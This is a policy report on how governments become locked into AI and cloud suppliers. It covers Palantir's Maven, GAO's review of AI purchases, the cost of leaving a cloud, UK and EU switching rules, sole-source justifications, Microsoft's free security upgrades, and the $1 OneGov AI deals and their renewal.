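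The Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Every US combatant command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

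Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that taxpayers paid for the platform's development but that Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military and its allies. This is consistent with CSIS's account, in which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled the computer-vision models. In September 2025, the Marine Corps bought a further licence to cover all Marines (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025).

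This outcome follows from the classes of data rights. When a company sells software commercially, buying more licences gives the government no greater rights in the code. If the department also paid Palantir to develop features specifically for Maven, it might have stronger rights in those features, but the contract terms that would settle this do not appear to be public. Like the flood-warning module, those features probably cannot run without the platform.

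The government controls the feeds that Maven receives from the government's own satellites, drones and other sensors. It may own some of the vision models or have broad rights in them, depending on its contracts with the companies that helped to build them. Maven officials told GAO that they had given several AI companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases, so there has been some competition to supply these models. The government does not own the platform or the commercial language models that work inside it. Public accounts of Maven do not establish who owns the connections to each data source, the workflows that units have built or the corrections that users have made to the AI's labels. A replacement platform would need all of these.

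Palantir presents Maven as an open platform. In 2024 it said Maven would improve interoperability and build on the department's existing investments. In March 2026, the company published examples of Maven working with other companies' software. In one, Maven took in objects detected by an outside AI system and let users ask about them in plain English. In another, it received detections from drone sensors. Palantir also says its software works with many AI models, though the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's Claude has cast some doubt on that claim. More generally, the company tells its customers that they own their data and can export it in standard formats.

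Critics such as Toh and Mullins reply that the military mostly rents its AI and therefore has little capacity to oversee the models, algorithms and data pipelines that guide its decisions. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI, starting with the data systems. They accept that this would cost more at first.

The two accounts are partly about different things. Both of Palantir's published examples bring outside data into Maven. They are good evidence that a smaller company can add a product to the platform, which matters for competition among such products, but weak evidence that the Pentagon could move its workflows, permissions and corrected labels to another platform. Exporting raw data in a standard format would help with such a move but, as the benefits agency's number 47 suggests, might not be enough. The most convincing test would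 be for another supplier to rebuild one command's system from an export and time the work. Neither side has pointed to such a trial.

The military may also not want to leave. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The Pentagon is also making its dependence more lasting. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the platform that the others depend on, that "would lock them in for a decade."

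### What GAO found in purchases of AI

GAO's April 2026 review of AI acquisitions provides some of the best evidence on whether agencies are repeating these mistakes. The auditors examined 13 acquisitions in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the cases for variety and say the results do not generalise to other purchases, so the review can show that a problem occurs and how it arises, but not how common it is across the government.

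Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, had difficulty establishing who owned data and intellectual property. Like the F-35's problems, FEMA's inability to share its damage assessments stemmed from the original contract, but the right FEMA lacked covered a model's outputs, which it needed for its everyday work. FEMA had stopped using the tool by February 2026.

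The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took more care over Maven. Before awarding contracts, its officials were unsure how much intellectual property they needed in order to keep future competition possible. They brought lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff together for a two-day summit on data rights and contract language. Afterwards, they still felt they needed more training on the clauses, but they wrote more specific terms on data ownership into later contracts. A small civilian agency is likely to find this even harder than one of the Pentagon's most prominent AI programmes did.

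The Army rejected proposals to license AI software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, on top of the cost of buying the vehicles. The total would have been more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of roughly 1,700. At that price, the AI licence for a vehicle that served for 20 years would cost $6 million. The Army was still developing the XM-30, so it could refuse without taking anything out of service, and it is now looking for a cheaper arrangement. It would have had much less bargaining power if the proposal had come as a renewal, with the vehicles in the field and crews trained to rely on the software. The licence price and annual total come from Army officials, and GAO does not give the suppliers' reasons for the price.

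All five agencies found AI costs hard to predict. Officials on another Army project said buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure that will support it for years. GSA chose to pay for its USAi chat platform by usage because it expected most employees to use it only lightly. This limits spending on unused licences, but the bill will rise if staff come to depend on the service.

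### Weights, prompts, logs and labels

Defence officials told GAO that programmes have the most leverage early in an acquisition, before they choose a supplier and build around its product. This probably applies to AI as well as weapons. When the Army's Stryker vehicle programme held a competition for a new weapon system, it gave bidders credit for offering wider data rights and obtained a complete set of technical data for the system. It had tried and failed to buy unlimited rights for the base vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a sole-source contract to support that vehicle, worth about $534 million over five years. Programmes can sometimes obtain data later, as the F/A-18 programme did when it bought a full data package with its last batch of aircraft, under a licence that gives the supplier first refusal on some of the work.

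But the rules for weapons are written for suppliers that deliver a design somebody else could follow. AI systems also change as the government uses them, and it is often unclear who owns the results.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When an agency pays to fine-tune a commercial model, it uses public money to change something built with private money, and it is unclear under the existing classes whether weights count as software, technical data or neither. Some fine-tuning methods alter the whole model, so the supplier could not hand over the result without also giving away its main product, and would understandably refuse or charge heavily. Other methods leave the original unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. A contract could easily give the agency that file, but the file works only with the model it was trained for. An agency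 that fine-tunes an open-weight model avoids most of this problem because it can keep the original as well.

An agency will normally have a good claim to prompts that its own staff write. But if an integrator's engineers write them as part of a commercial service, the integrator may treat them as its own product, even if they consist largely of the agency's rules. Staff may also build their instructions inside the supplier's tools. For example, Palantir's documentation describes Maven Logic, which lets users create functions that rely on language models without writing code. Those users may own the ideas behind their functions but be unable to run the functions anywhere else.

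Logs record what people asked a system, what it answered and which version of the model produced the answer. An agency needs them to investigate mistakes, and can also use them to build realistic tests for a replacement. The supplier may want them to improve its product. GSA's contract terms for USAi set out who owns the data and limit how suppliers can use their access to employees' chats. Such limits protect confidentiality, but an agency that wants to leave a supplier also needs its own copy of the logs that it can search without the supplier's software.

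Labels are people's judgments about the right answer. Maven users create them when they check whether the AI has identified an object correctly, and a supplier can use them to train a better model. An agency can easily give these judgments away, as FEMA did. Its staff advised their imaging supplier on how to make the damage model more accurate, and found that the model struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They did not document any of this, so FEMA had no record to give to another company or to its own staff who might use the same contract later.

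Several officials with more experience of buying AI told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. That seems right, especially for labels, because they can outlast any one model. To train a replacement model on them, a new supplier needs the original images or records and the instructions the labellers followed, as well as the right to use all this material. A clause saying only that the government owns "its data" may not cover all of these.

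## How hard is it for a government to leave a cloud?

The AI that governments rent often runs on the same clouds as their records, so an agency that changes its AI supplier may also have to move some of its data and systems to another cloud. The fees suppliers charge for moving data out are usually a small part of the cost of leaving a cloud, although public debate has concentrated on them.

### What a move involves

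Suppose a benefits agency runs its case-handling system on one cloud and wants to move it to another.

Engineers copy all the agency's records to the new cloud. Caseworkers continue to change records in the meantime, so the engineers must also keep copying those changes until the new system takes over.

Leaving a cloud is harder when an agency's programs use services that exist only on that cloud. Suppliers offer ready-made databases, monitoring tools and network links that save the agency a lot of work at first but work only on their own cloud. When the agency leaves, its programmers must find an equivalent for each one and rewrite every program that uses it. Some of what an agency rents is generic and easier to move. A container packages a program with the supporting software it needs, so that it can run on different machines, and Kubernetes, a free program for managing large numbers of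 containers, works on all the big clouds.

Each cloud has its own system for deciding which people and programs can open what. A large agency may have thousands of these rules and must translate all of them to move to another cloud. A mistake can lock caseworkers out or expose medical records. Encryption keys often cannot leave the service that holds them, in which case the agency must encrypt its data again with new keys.

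A US government system rebuilt on a new cloud needs a new security approval, called an authority to operate. A system on an approved platform normally inherits many of that platform's security controls, so its owners have to provide evidence only for the system's own controls. They have to redo much of that evidence when they move to a new platform.

An agency switching clouds keeps its old system running while it tests the new one, and for some time after the changeover in case something fails. During this period it pays for two clouds, and its staff have to maintain both.

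An AI assistant that answers questions from case files has to go through the same steps. It depends especially on the identity rules, because it must not reveal files the user isn't allowed to open.

### Why the transfer fee is rarely the main cost

Cloud suppliers generally let customers bring data in for free but charge an egress fee, priced per gigabyte, for taking it out. In 2025, Amazon's list prices for its main US regions started at $0.09 per gigabyte and fell in steps to $0.05 for everything above 150 terabytes a month. At those prices, moving out 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) in one month would have cost about $254,000.

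Storing a second copy of the data soon costs more than transferring it. At about $0.02 per gigabyte a month, a typical list price for standard storage, a second copy of 5 petabytes costs $100,000 a month, and the total passes the transfer fee in the third month. The transfer can also be slow. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 46 days to carry 5 petabytes running at full speed without interruption, and 93 days at half speed.

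The fee matters more when an agency keeps its records on one cloud and regularly sends them to an AI model on another. How much it matters then depends on how much data the agency sends. At $0.05 per gigabyte, an agency that sends 100 gigabytes of documents a day would pay $150 a month, while one that sends 50 terabytes of satellite images a day would pay $75,000 a month. The second agency might reasonably decide to use whatever image models its existing cloud offers.

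### The Navy system that stayed on Azure

The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the US Navy's ships, runs a cloud platform on Microsoft's Azure. Fifteen Navy organisations use it for work such as tracking which ships are ready to sail, analysing weapons tests and running war games. In September 2025 the Navy gave Microsoft a new order for the platform without competition (Washington Technology, *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk*, 2025).

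NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* lists the Azure services the platform depends on, including its database, encryption key store, monitoring and private network links. One of these services moves data between networks with different security classifications. Other suppliers have similar products, but NAVSEA had verified only Microsoft's for the types and volumes of data involved. To host the platform on another cloud, the government "would need to re-engineer the solution from the ground up" and get new security approvals.

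NAVSEA put the delay at 36 months or more and blacked out the cost in the public version. The cost came out later because G2 Ops, a small business that had been running the old environment, filed a protest against the award with GAO, which rules on such disputes. GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) gives the Navy's estimate as $80 million. The order itself was worth about $64.6 million.

At $0.05 per gigabyte, the Navy would have to move 1,600 petabytes before the transfer fee reached $80 million. The estimate also seems to cover only the rebuilding, since NAVSEA lists running two platforms at once as an additional cost.

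No rival could have overcome this by charging less. The order lasts up to three years and averages about $21.5 million a year. To recover $80 million over three years at a 5% discount rate, the Navy would have to save about $29 million a year, which is more than the whole bill. Over ten years, it would have to save $10.4 million a year, a little under half the bill. A move might therefore make sense for an agency that could plan a decade ahead, but not for officials deciding on a three-year order with the old contract about to expire.

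The $80 million estimate may be unreliable, because officials who want to avoid a competition have to show that only one supplier will do, which gives them little incentive to look for a cheaper way to leave. NAVSEA also gave Amazon an order without competition that month, for a different environment. A second GAO decision reports that NAVSEA put the cost of leaving Amazon at $75 million and the delay, again, at 36 months or more. The similarity suggests that the estimates are rough. GAO did not check either figure, because the protests were mainly about whether G2 Ops had a claim to the work under a research programme for small businesses. GAO rejected that claim, and G2 Ops sued over the Microsoft order in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026).

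NAVSEA asked Amazon, Google and Oracle, which hold places on the same Pentagon cloud contract. All three said they could not support the full requirement "in its current configuration or timeframe". This was unsurprising, since the current configuration consisted of Microsoft products. It would have been more useful to ask what they would charge to build an equivalent and how long it would take, but with months left on the old contract, NAVSEA could not have used the answer. The Navy department awarded competitive orders for cloud services to Google and Oracle that December (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders for Google Cloud*). These orders may help with new systems, but they don't make the existing one easier to move.

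The Navy did regain some control. The order pays for a move from a contractor-operated environment to Bluewater, which the government designed and owns, though this part of Bluewater still runs on Azure. Who controls access to Azure can matter a good deal. G2 Ops told GAO that Microsoft had repeatedly refused to renew the firm's licence to resell Azure, although G2 Ops thought it could get one elsewhere.

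NAVSEA also plans to use open container standards so that it can move work between clouds more easily. Containers would make the programs easier to move, but not the keys, permissions and network links around them. A 36-month rebuild would also take as long as the whole order, so for the Navy to have a real choice in 2028, it would have had to start rebuilding almost immediately.

An AI model added to a platform like this would take its data, permissions and keys from Azure. The Navy could probably replace the model with another on Azure fairly easily. To use a model that Azure doesn't offer, the Navy would have to send data across a classified boundary or begin the rebuild.

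### Britain's cloud investigation

The Navy case concerns one system. The best evidence on a whole market comes from the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Cloud services market investigation*, which ran from October 2023 to July 2025. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of this spending. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports that Google had 5–10% and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier in a year.

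Some of those who stayed may have been satisfied, since customers told the CMA they valued the two companies' new products. Customers' views on transfer fees are hard to interpret. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* notes that a customer who has never considered leaving may not know whether the fees would matter, and that answers may depend on how large the other obstacles seem. The CMA therefore suggested giving more weight to customers who had switched or considered switching.

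They concluded that both companies had significant market power, and that transfer fees and technical incompatibility between clouds restricted customers' choice. A third problem was specific to Microsoft, which charges AWS and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers who run the same software on Azure. A public body that depends on Microsoft's databases would therefore pay more every year after leaving Azure, in addition to the one-time cost of a rebuild. A rival cloud would have to be cheaper in other respects to make up the difference.

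Both companies disputed the findings at the time. Microsoft said the market was more dynamic and competitive than ever, partly because of AI, and Amazon called the proposed intervention unwarranted.

The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services and opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on licensing (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition*, 2026).

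The commitments deal mainly with transfer fees. UK customers who switch can move their data out free for at least 180 days, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. The longer period should help large agencies, since a 5-petabyte transfer at half speed would have missed both of the old deadlines. Customers now also qualify for free transfers when they leave a single service, a change that The Stack highlighted. An agency could therefore move one AI workload and keep the rest of its cloud. The companies agreed to write these terms into contracts and to charge no more than cost for data that customers regularly send between clouds.

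Tech Policy Press reported a debate about whether the regulator was doing enough, and Computer Weekly found that the industry broadly welcomed the decision but doubted how much "bite" it would have. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, go further. They call the elimination of transfer fees "benignly unproductive" and would rather lawmakers address how the largest suppliers bundle their products. The Navy's figures support their view of the fees. Still, a government loses nothing by accepting free transfers, and the fee could be a substantial part of the cost of moving a large archive with little software attached.

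The CMA has since turned to the harder parts of a migration. At its first progress check in October 2026, it acknowledged that AWS and Microsoft had dropped switching fees and begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. But it also wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds and to move systems from one cloud to another (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, 2026). In November it asked developers for evidence about identity management and Kubernetes (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). NAVSEA had named much the same obstacles a year earlier. The next progress update is due in spring 2027, and the CMA has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

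For AI, the investigation into business software may matter more. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for a group of products including Windows, Office and its databases. It would examine how Microsoft licenses software to rival clouds and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Microsoft disagrees and says all its products, including Copilot, are open and work with others. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

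AI may also make leaving easier. The CMA expects AI coding tools to reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree". Both companies now offer AI migration tools, although the one Microsoft released in November 2025 was designed mainly to move customers from their own machines into Azure.

### The EU's switching rules

The European Union has turned some of these promises into law. The switching rules in its Data Act, which have applied since 12 September 2025, cover public and private customers of cloud services and set out a timetable for switching.

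| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice | The contract may require at most two months |
| Transition | The supplier must normally complete its part within 30 days |
| Extension by the supplier | Up to seven months in total, if 30 days is technically unfeasible; it must give reasons within 14 working days of the request |
| Extension by the customer | Once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate |
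| Retrieval | At least 30 further days to collect data, after which the supplier must erase them |

If an agency gave two months' notice on 1 February 2027 and its supplier took the full seven months, the transition would end around 1 November. The supplier has to keep the service running and help with the move throughout. Nine months would be far too short for a rebuild like the Navy's, so the customer's right to extend may be the most valuable part of the timetable for a government, although the agency would still have to pay for the old service while using it.

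Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge a customer for switching clouds, but no more than the switch costs the supplier. From that date they may not charge for switching at all, as Stevens (2026) explains in *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*. When a customer uses two clouds at once, Article 34 of the Data Act still lets suppliers charge what it costs them to transfer data between the two. An agency that keeps its records on one cloud and its AI model on another could therefore still have to pay. Suppliers may also still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, because these do not count as switching charges.

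The Act requires less of suppliers whose services are hardest to leave. A supplier of basic computing and storage must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve comparable results on the new cloud. Suppliers of more specialised services, such as managed databases, must provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common machine-readable format. The Act does not require them to develop new technology or hand over trade secrets. AWS has responded by publishing a register of the structures and formats in which customers can export data from more than 200 services. The register would help an agency interpret its exported data, but the agency's programmers would still have to replace the service that used the data.

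Most hosted AI services probably fall under the Act, because its definition of a data processing service is broad. An agency that uses one should be able to export the material it put in and the answers it received. But the protection for trade secrets may prevent the agency from demanding the weights of a model it paid to fine-tune.

The European Commission proposed softening the rules in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Suppliers of custom-built services other than basic computing and storage would be exempt from most of the switching obligations for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. Smaller suppliers would get similar relief. Governments buy a lot of custom-built software, so the proposal would weaken their rights under older contracts that are hard to leave. The Data Act doesn't apply in Britain, but Microsoft has promised to adopt there any cloud standards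 it adopts under the Act, and AWS has agreed to work with the CMA towards doing the same.

### Schleswig-Holstein

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has carried out a large move away from Microsoft. In April 2024 it decided to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, a free alternative, on about 30,000 government computers. It also replaced Microsoft's email system with two open-source products, Open-Xchange and Thunderbird. The email move took about six months, finished in early October 2025 and covered more than 40,000 mailboxes containing well over 100 million messages and calendar entries.

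By December 2025, nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, according to the state's digital ministry. Most of the rest still needed Word or Excel because specialised government applications depended on them. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, or roughly €500 per workplace, and to make a one-off investment of €9 million that year. At that rate, the savings would cover the investment in a little over seven months. These figures do not appear to include the time employees lost during the changeover.

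That time may have been considerable. Judges and other staff complained about disruption to their email, and the digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, acknowledged the problems in a letter to employees. An opposition politician said that far fewer than 80% of staff could work properly with the new software, however many workplaces had been converted.

This move was easier than the Navy's. Email follows common standards, so different suppliers' servers can exchange messages, and LibreOffice opens most Word documents. The state was also mainly replacing office software, not rebuilding applications that ran on one company's cloud. Progress was slower in the remaining fifth of workplaces, which did have such applications. Still, the state's experience shows that a government can move tens of thousands of people off a dominant supplier if it accepts some disruption and ministers keep supporting the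 project after complaints begin.

The move also affects how the state can buy AI. Copilot is the easiest assistant for most governments to adopt because Microsoft sells it as part of the software their office staff already use. Schleswig-Holstein has largely given up that convenience and will have to connect an assistant to its new software itself. However, its documents are increasingly in an open format that any supplier's model can read.

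## How do governments end up with a single supplier?

The law normally requires a government to give a reason for buying without competition. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom accept similar reasons, shown here in simplified form.

| Ground | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one capable supplier | Only one responsible source can do the work, and no other product will meet the need | Competition is absent for technical reasons, and there is no reasonable alternative | As in the EU |
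| Exclusive rights | Patents, copyright or data rights can help to show that only one source exists | Only the holder of the rights can supply, and there is no reasonable alternative | As in the EU |
| Urgency | Delay would seriously injure the government | Extreme urgency that the buyer could not foresee and did not cause | As in the EU |
| Compatibility with what is installed | Follow-on work on a major system or highly specialised equipment, if a new supplier would mean unacceptable delay or duplicate costs that competition would not recover | Extra goods from the original supplier, if different ones would be incompatible or disproportionately hard to run; normally for up to three years | Similar to the EU, but also covers services |

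European and British buyers cannot skip competition by citing an emergency they caused. US law is looser, although it does forbid agencies to skip competition because they failed to plan ahead. In September 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) sought an AI tool to redact documents requested under freedom of information law. HHS named Anata as the sole responsible source and said that its backlog of requests and the risk of lawsuits ruled out even limited competition. Other companies had a week to respond. Such backlogs usually build up over years, so a European authority would probably struggle to call one unforeseeable.

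### How one purchase justifies the next

A high switching cost keeps a buyer with its supplier and also gives it a legal argument for not inviting competitors. The Navy made this argument for its Azure platform. ProPublica found a smaller example from 2024, when the agency that runs the Defense Department's IT planned to place a $5.2 million order directly with Microsoft because switching "would result in additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts". Similarly, in a May 2026 notice reposted by G2Xchange (2026), HHS named the reseller Carahsoft as the only source able to support the proprietary platform that its own purchasing system runs on.

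Such justifications may be accurate, which makes them hard to challenge. Each award adds more data, training and connections to the supplier's product, so the next justification is stronger. Officials may write it years after the decisions that could have kept other suppliers in contention.

EU law goes furthest in requiring courts to review the earlier decisions that left a buyer with one supplier. The Czech finance ministry bought a tax administration system from IBM in 1992. In 2016 the tax authorities gave IBM a maintenance contract without competition because IBM held the copyright in the source code. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2025 that a buyer may not use exclusive rights to justify skipping competition if it is responsible for the exclusivity. National courts must consider the buyer's conduct since the first contract, including whether it could have ended the exclusivity.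 The case arose under an older directive, but the current one contains a similar exception and also bars buyers from artificially narrowing their requirements. Under US law, the main question is whether another supplier could do the work now.

### Routes that need no sole-source award

The Defense Department can pay a company to build a prototype under an other transaction agreement and then give the same company a follow-on production contract without a new competition. The main legal conditions are that the department chose the company for the prototype competitively and that the company completed the prototype successfully. The department avoids having to start again after testing a product, but a competition for a small prototype can decide a far larger contract. A company that judged the prototype too small to bid for may never get a chance to compete for the production work.

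GAO enforced the limits of this rule in 2018. REAN Cloud had worked on a prototype for moving military systems to the cloud, and the department planned to give it a production agreement worth up to $950 million. Oracle protested, and the department cut the ceiling to $65 million soon afterwards. GAO still upheld the protest, because the prototype agreement had not provided for follow-on production and REAN had not finished the prototype. The department's 2025 agreements with AI developers used the same legal route, so they could also lead to follow-on production contracts if they meet the rule's conditions.

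An **enterprise agreement** sets prices and terms for a whole organisation, whose units then place orders under it. In 2025 the US Army signed one with Palantir that caps spending at $10 billion over up to ten years. It merged 75 contracts, 15 prime contracts and 60 related ones. The Army said this would bring volume discounts, remove resellers' fees and speed up software purchases. Other parts of the Defense Department can also use the agreement.

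Although the ceiling doesn't commit the government to spending $10 billion, it makes Palantir the easiest supplier to use, because a unit can place an order for Palantir's software but has to arrange a separate purchase for a rival's. Merging the 75 contracts also removed many of their separate end dates. When one contract ended, officials could try another supplier for that job at modest risk. That will be harder if most of the work depends on a single agreement.

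Some competitions have only one eligible bidder because only one product has the required security approval. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, the government's shared security review. The process is expensive and slow, which favours large companies.

FedRAMP approval also does not guarantee that the approved product is the safest. According to a ProPublica report quoted in Schneier's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*, federal reviewers found in late 2024 that Microsoft had not properly documented the security of one of its main government clouds. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP approved the product after a five-year process despite serious reservations, partly because it lacked the resources to continue. Former employees now describe FedRAMP as little more than a rubber stamp, though GSA, which runs it, says its oversight has become stronger. Lighter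 reviews might let more suppliers compete, but agencies would have less reason to trust the approval.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

Suppliers can also win a government's business by giving their product away. In 2021, after Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product in the SolarWinds attack, President Biden asked technology companies to help secure federal systems. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and gave agencies up to a year's free use of the security features in G5, its most expensive government licence. ProPublica reported in 2024 that G5 retailed for nearly 60% more than G3, the licence many federal employees had. Agencies had resisted the upgrade for years because of its price and because they already had security products from other companies.

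Microsoft had already tried a simpler giveaway, a one-year trial of an auditing tool, but fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. This time it sent consultants to work inside agencies, install the upgrades and train staff. Former salespeople told ProPublica that this made the upgrades "sticky". The salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products that G5 had made redundant. An agency that followed this advice would have to buy those products again if it left G5.

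According to the salespeople, all the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every military branch, began paying for G5 when their agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. Executives at two competing security companies said they had lost federal business as a result. Others, still working to get their products approved for government use, said there were now few contracts to compete for.

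The offer did not involve a competition. A 1947 opinion from what is now GAO lets agencies accept free services if the supplier agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment. Microsoft used such agreements for the consultants and treated the upgrades as a 100% discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free products might count as illegal gratuities, though he knew of no case that had applied the gratuities rule this way.

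Microsoft said its only aim was to meet an urgent government request and that agencies were free to choose other suppliers. The Defense Department said it had tested several companies' products, but would not name them.

ProPublica's evidence is strongest on Microsoft's intentions. It interviewed eight former employees who had worked on the offer, most of whom spoke anonymously. Three people said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which free users would become paying customers. One named source now works for a competitor. It is harder to know what agencies would have bought without the offer. The SolarWinds attack had given them good reason to spend more on security, and some would probably have upgraded anyway.

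### AI for a dollar

OneGov is a GSA programme that negotiates software prices for the whole federal government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and Google offered Gemini for $0.47, as Bell (2025), in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*, describes. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would therefore have paid $191,000. (GSA's own list of offers later gave the new price as $1 per user, which would still have been only $1,000.)

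The ChatGPT offer included unlimited use of advanced models for only 60 days, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. It also did not set prices for use after the first year. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, warned that agencies would then face recurring bills for licences, cloud capacity, security, data engineering, training and model use (Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026)).

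Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI from different suppliers, protested to GAO within days, claiming that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals bypassed competition and would cause lock-in. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, objected to one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five", as Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports.

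GSA denies that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in. It says agencies must still follow the normal ordering rules, which include getting quotes, and can choose the products that suit them. Quotes do little to protect a company like Ask Sage, because a supplier charging a normal price can hardly beat one charging a dollar. But several large developers made similar offers, so agencies could compare their products on quality.

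By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, said in a webinar that the deals might not technically tie agencies to one product but had already created what she calls behavioural lock-in. Staff get used to a tool and build projects in it, and most would rather keep it than switch. In a paper that March, she had warned that agencies would lose their leverage at renewal.

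ProPublica has compared the deals with Microsoft's free upgrades. The comparison is a fair warning about price, but Microsoft's consultants also changed agencies' security systems and removed rival products. Staff can start using a chatbot without those changes, so it should be easier to drop, at least until an agency connects its records to the chatbot and builds agents on it.

### What happened at renewal

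The first OneGov AI deals began to run out in autumn 2026.

| Product | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage prices, with no licence fee or minimum order, from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage prices, with no minimum order |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Offer extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per organisation | First offer listed until 14 March 2027 |

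Tillipman's warning has proved only partly right so far. OpenAI waived a licence fee that is normally $15 per user per month, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic announced its discount the following month (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*), and Google has again extended its deal for Gemini (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Suppliers would have had less reason to offer these terms if they had thought agencies had no alternative. Competition between three strong products probably protected agencies better than anything in the original deals.

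But agencies that buy ChatGPT or Claude on these terms now pay by use, which makes the bill hard to predict. The research firm Forrester warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. In a hypothetical example, an agency gives 1,000 people access at half price. At list prices, 950 of them each use $10 worth of AI a month, and 50 programmers and analysts each use $1,000 worth. The agency pays $357,000 a year, 84% of it for those 50 people. If the discount ends and usage stays the same, the bill doubles to $714,000. An agency that had paid $1 the year before might not have budgeted for either amount.

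The programme's savings are also hard to interpret. GSA says the AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, but it does not explain the calculation. If GSA compared the offers with full commercial prices, much of the saving is on software that agencies would not otherwise have bought.

The HHS case shows how quickly a trial can become a reason to buy without competition. The department gave all its staff access to Claude in December 2025, then disabled it in early 2026 after the Trump administration turned against Anthropic. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, as saying that the decision could "wipe out 18 months of efforts". By October, Claude was evidently back in use and the $1 deal was about to end. HHS announced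 that it intended to give Anthropic a limited contract without competition, to keep the service running while it prepared a competition among several suppliers.

The HHS notice said only Claude could meet the department's needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. It defined the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which only Anthropic could provide. Tillipman called this a questionable use of sole-sourcing and an apparent admission of dependence (Alder, 2026, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*).

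A short contract that prevents a gap in service is easy to defend, and HHS said it would hold a competition afterwards. The claim that no other product would meet HHS's needs is much weaker, because several companies sell tools that draft and summarise, and the FDA had already begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini that year. HHS also knew from the start that the $1 price was temporary, so it could have started its competition earlier.

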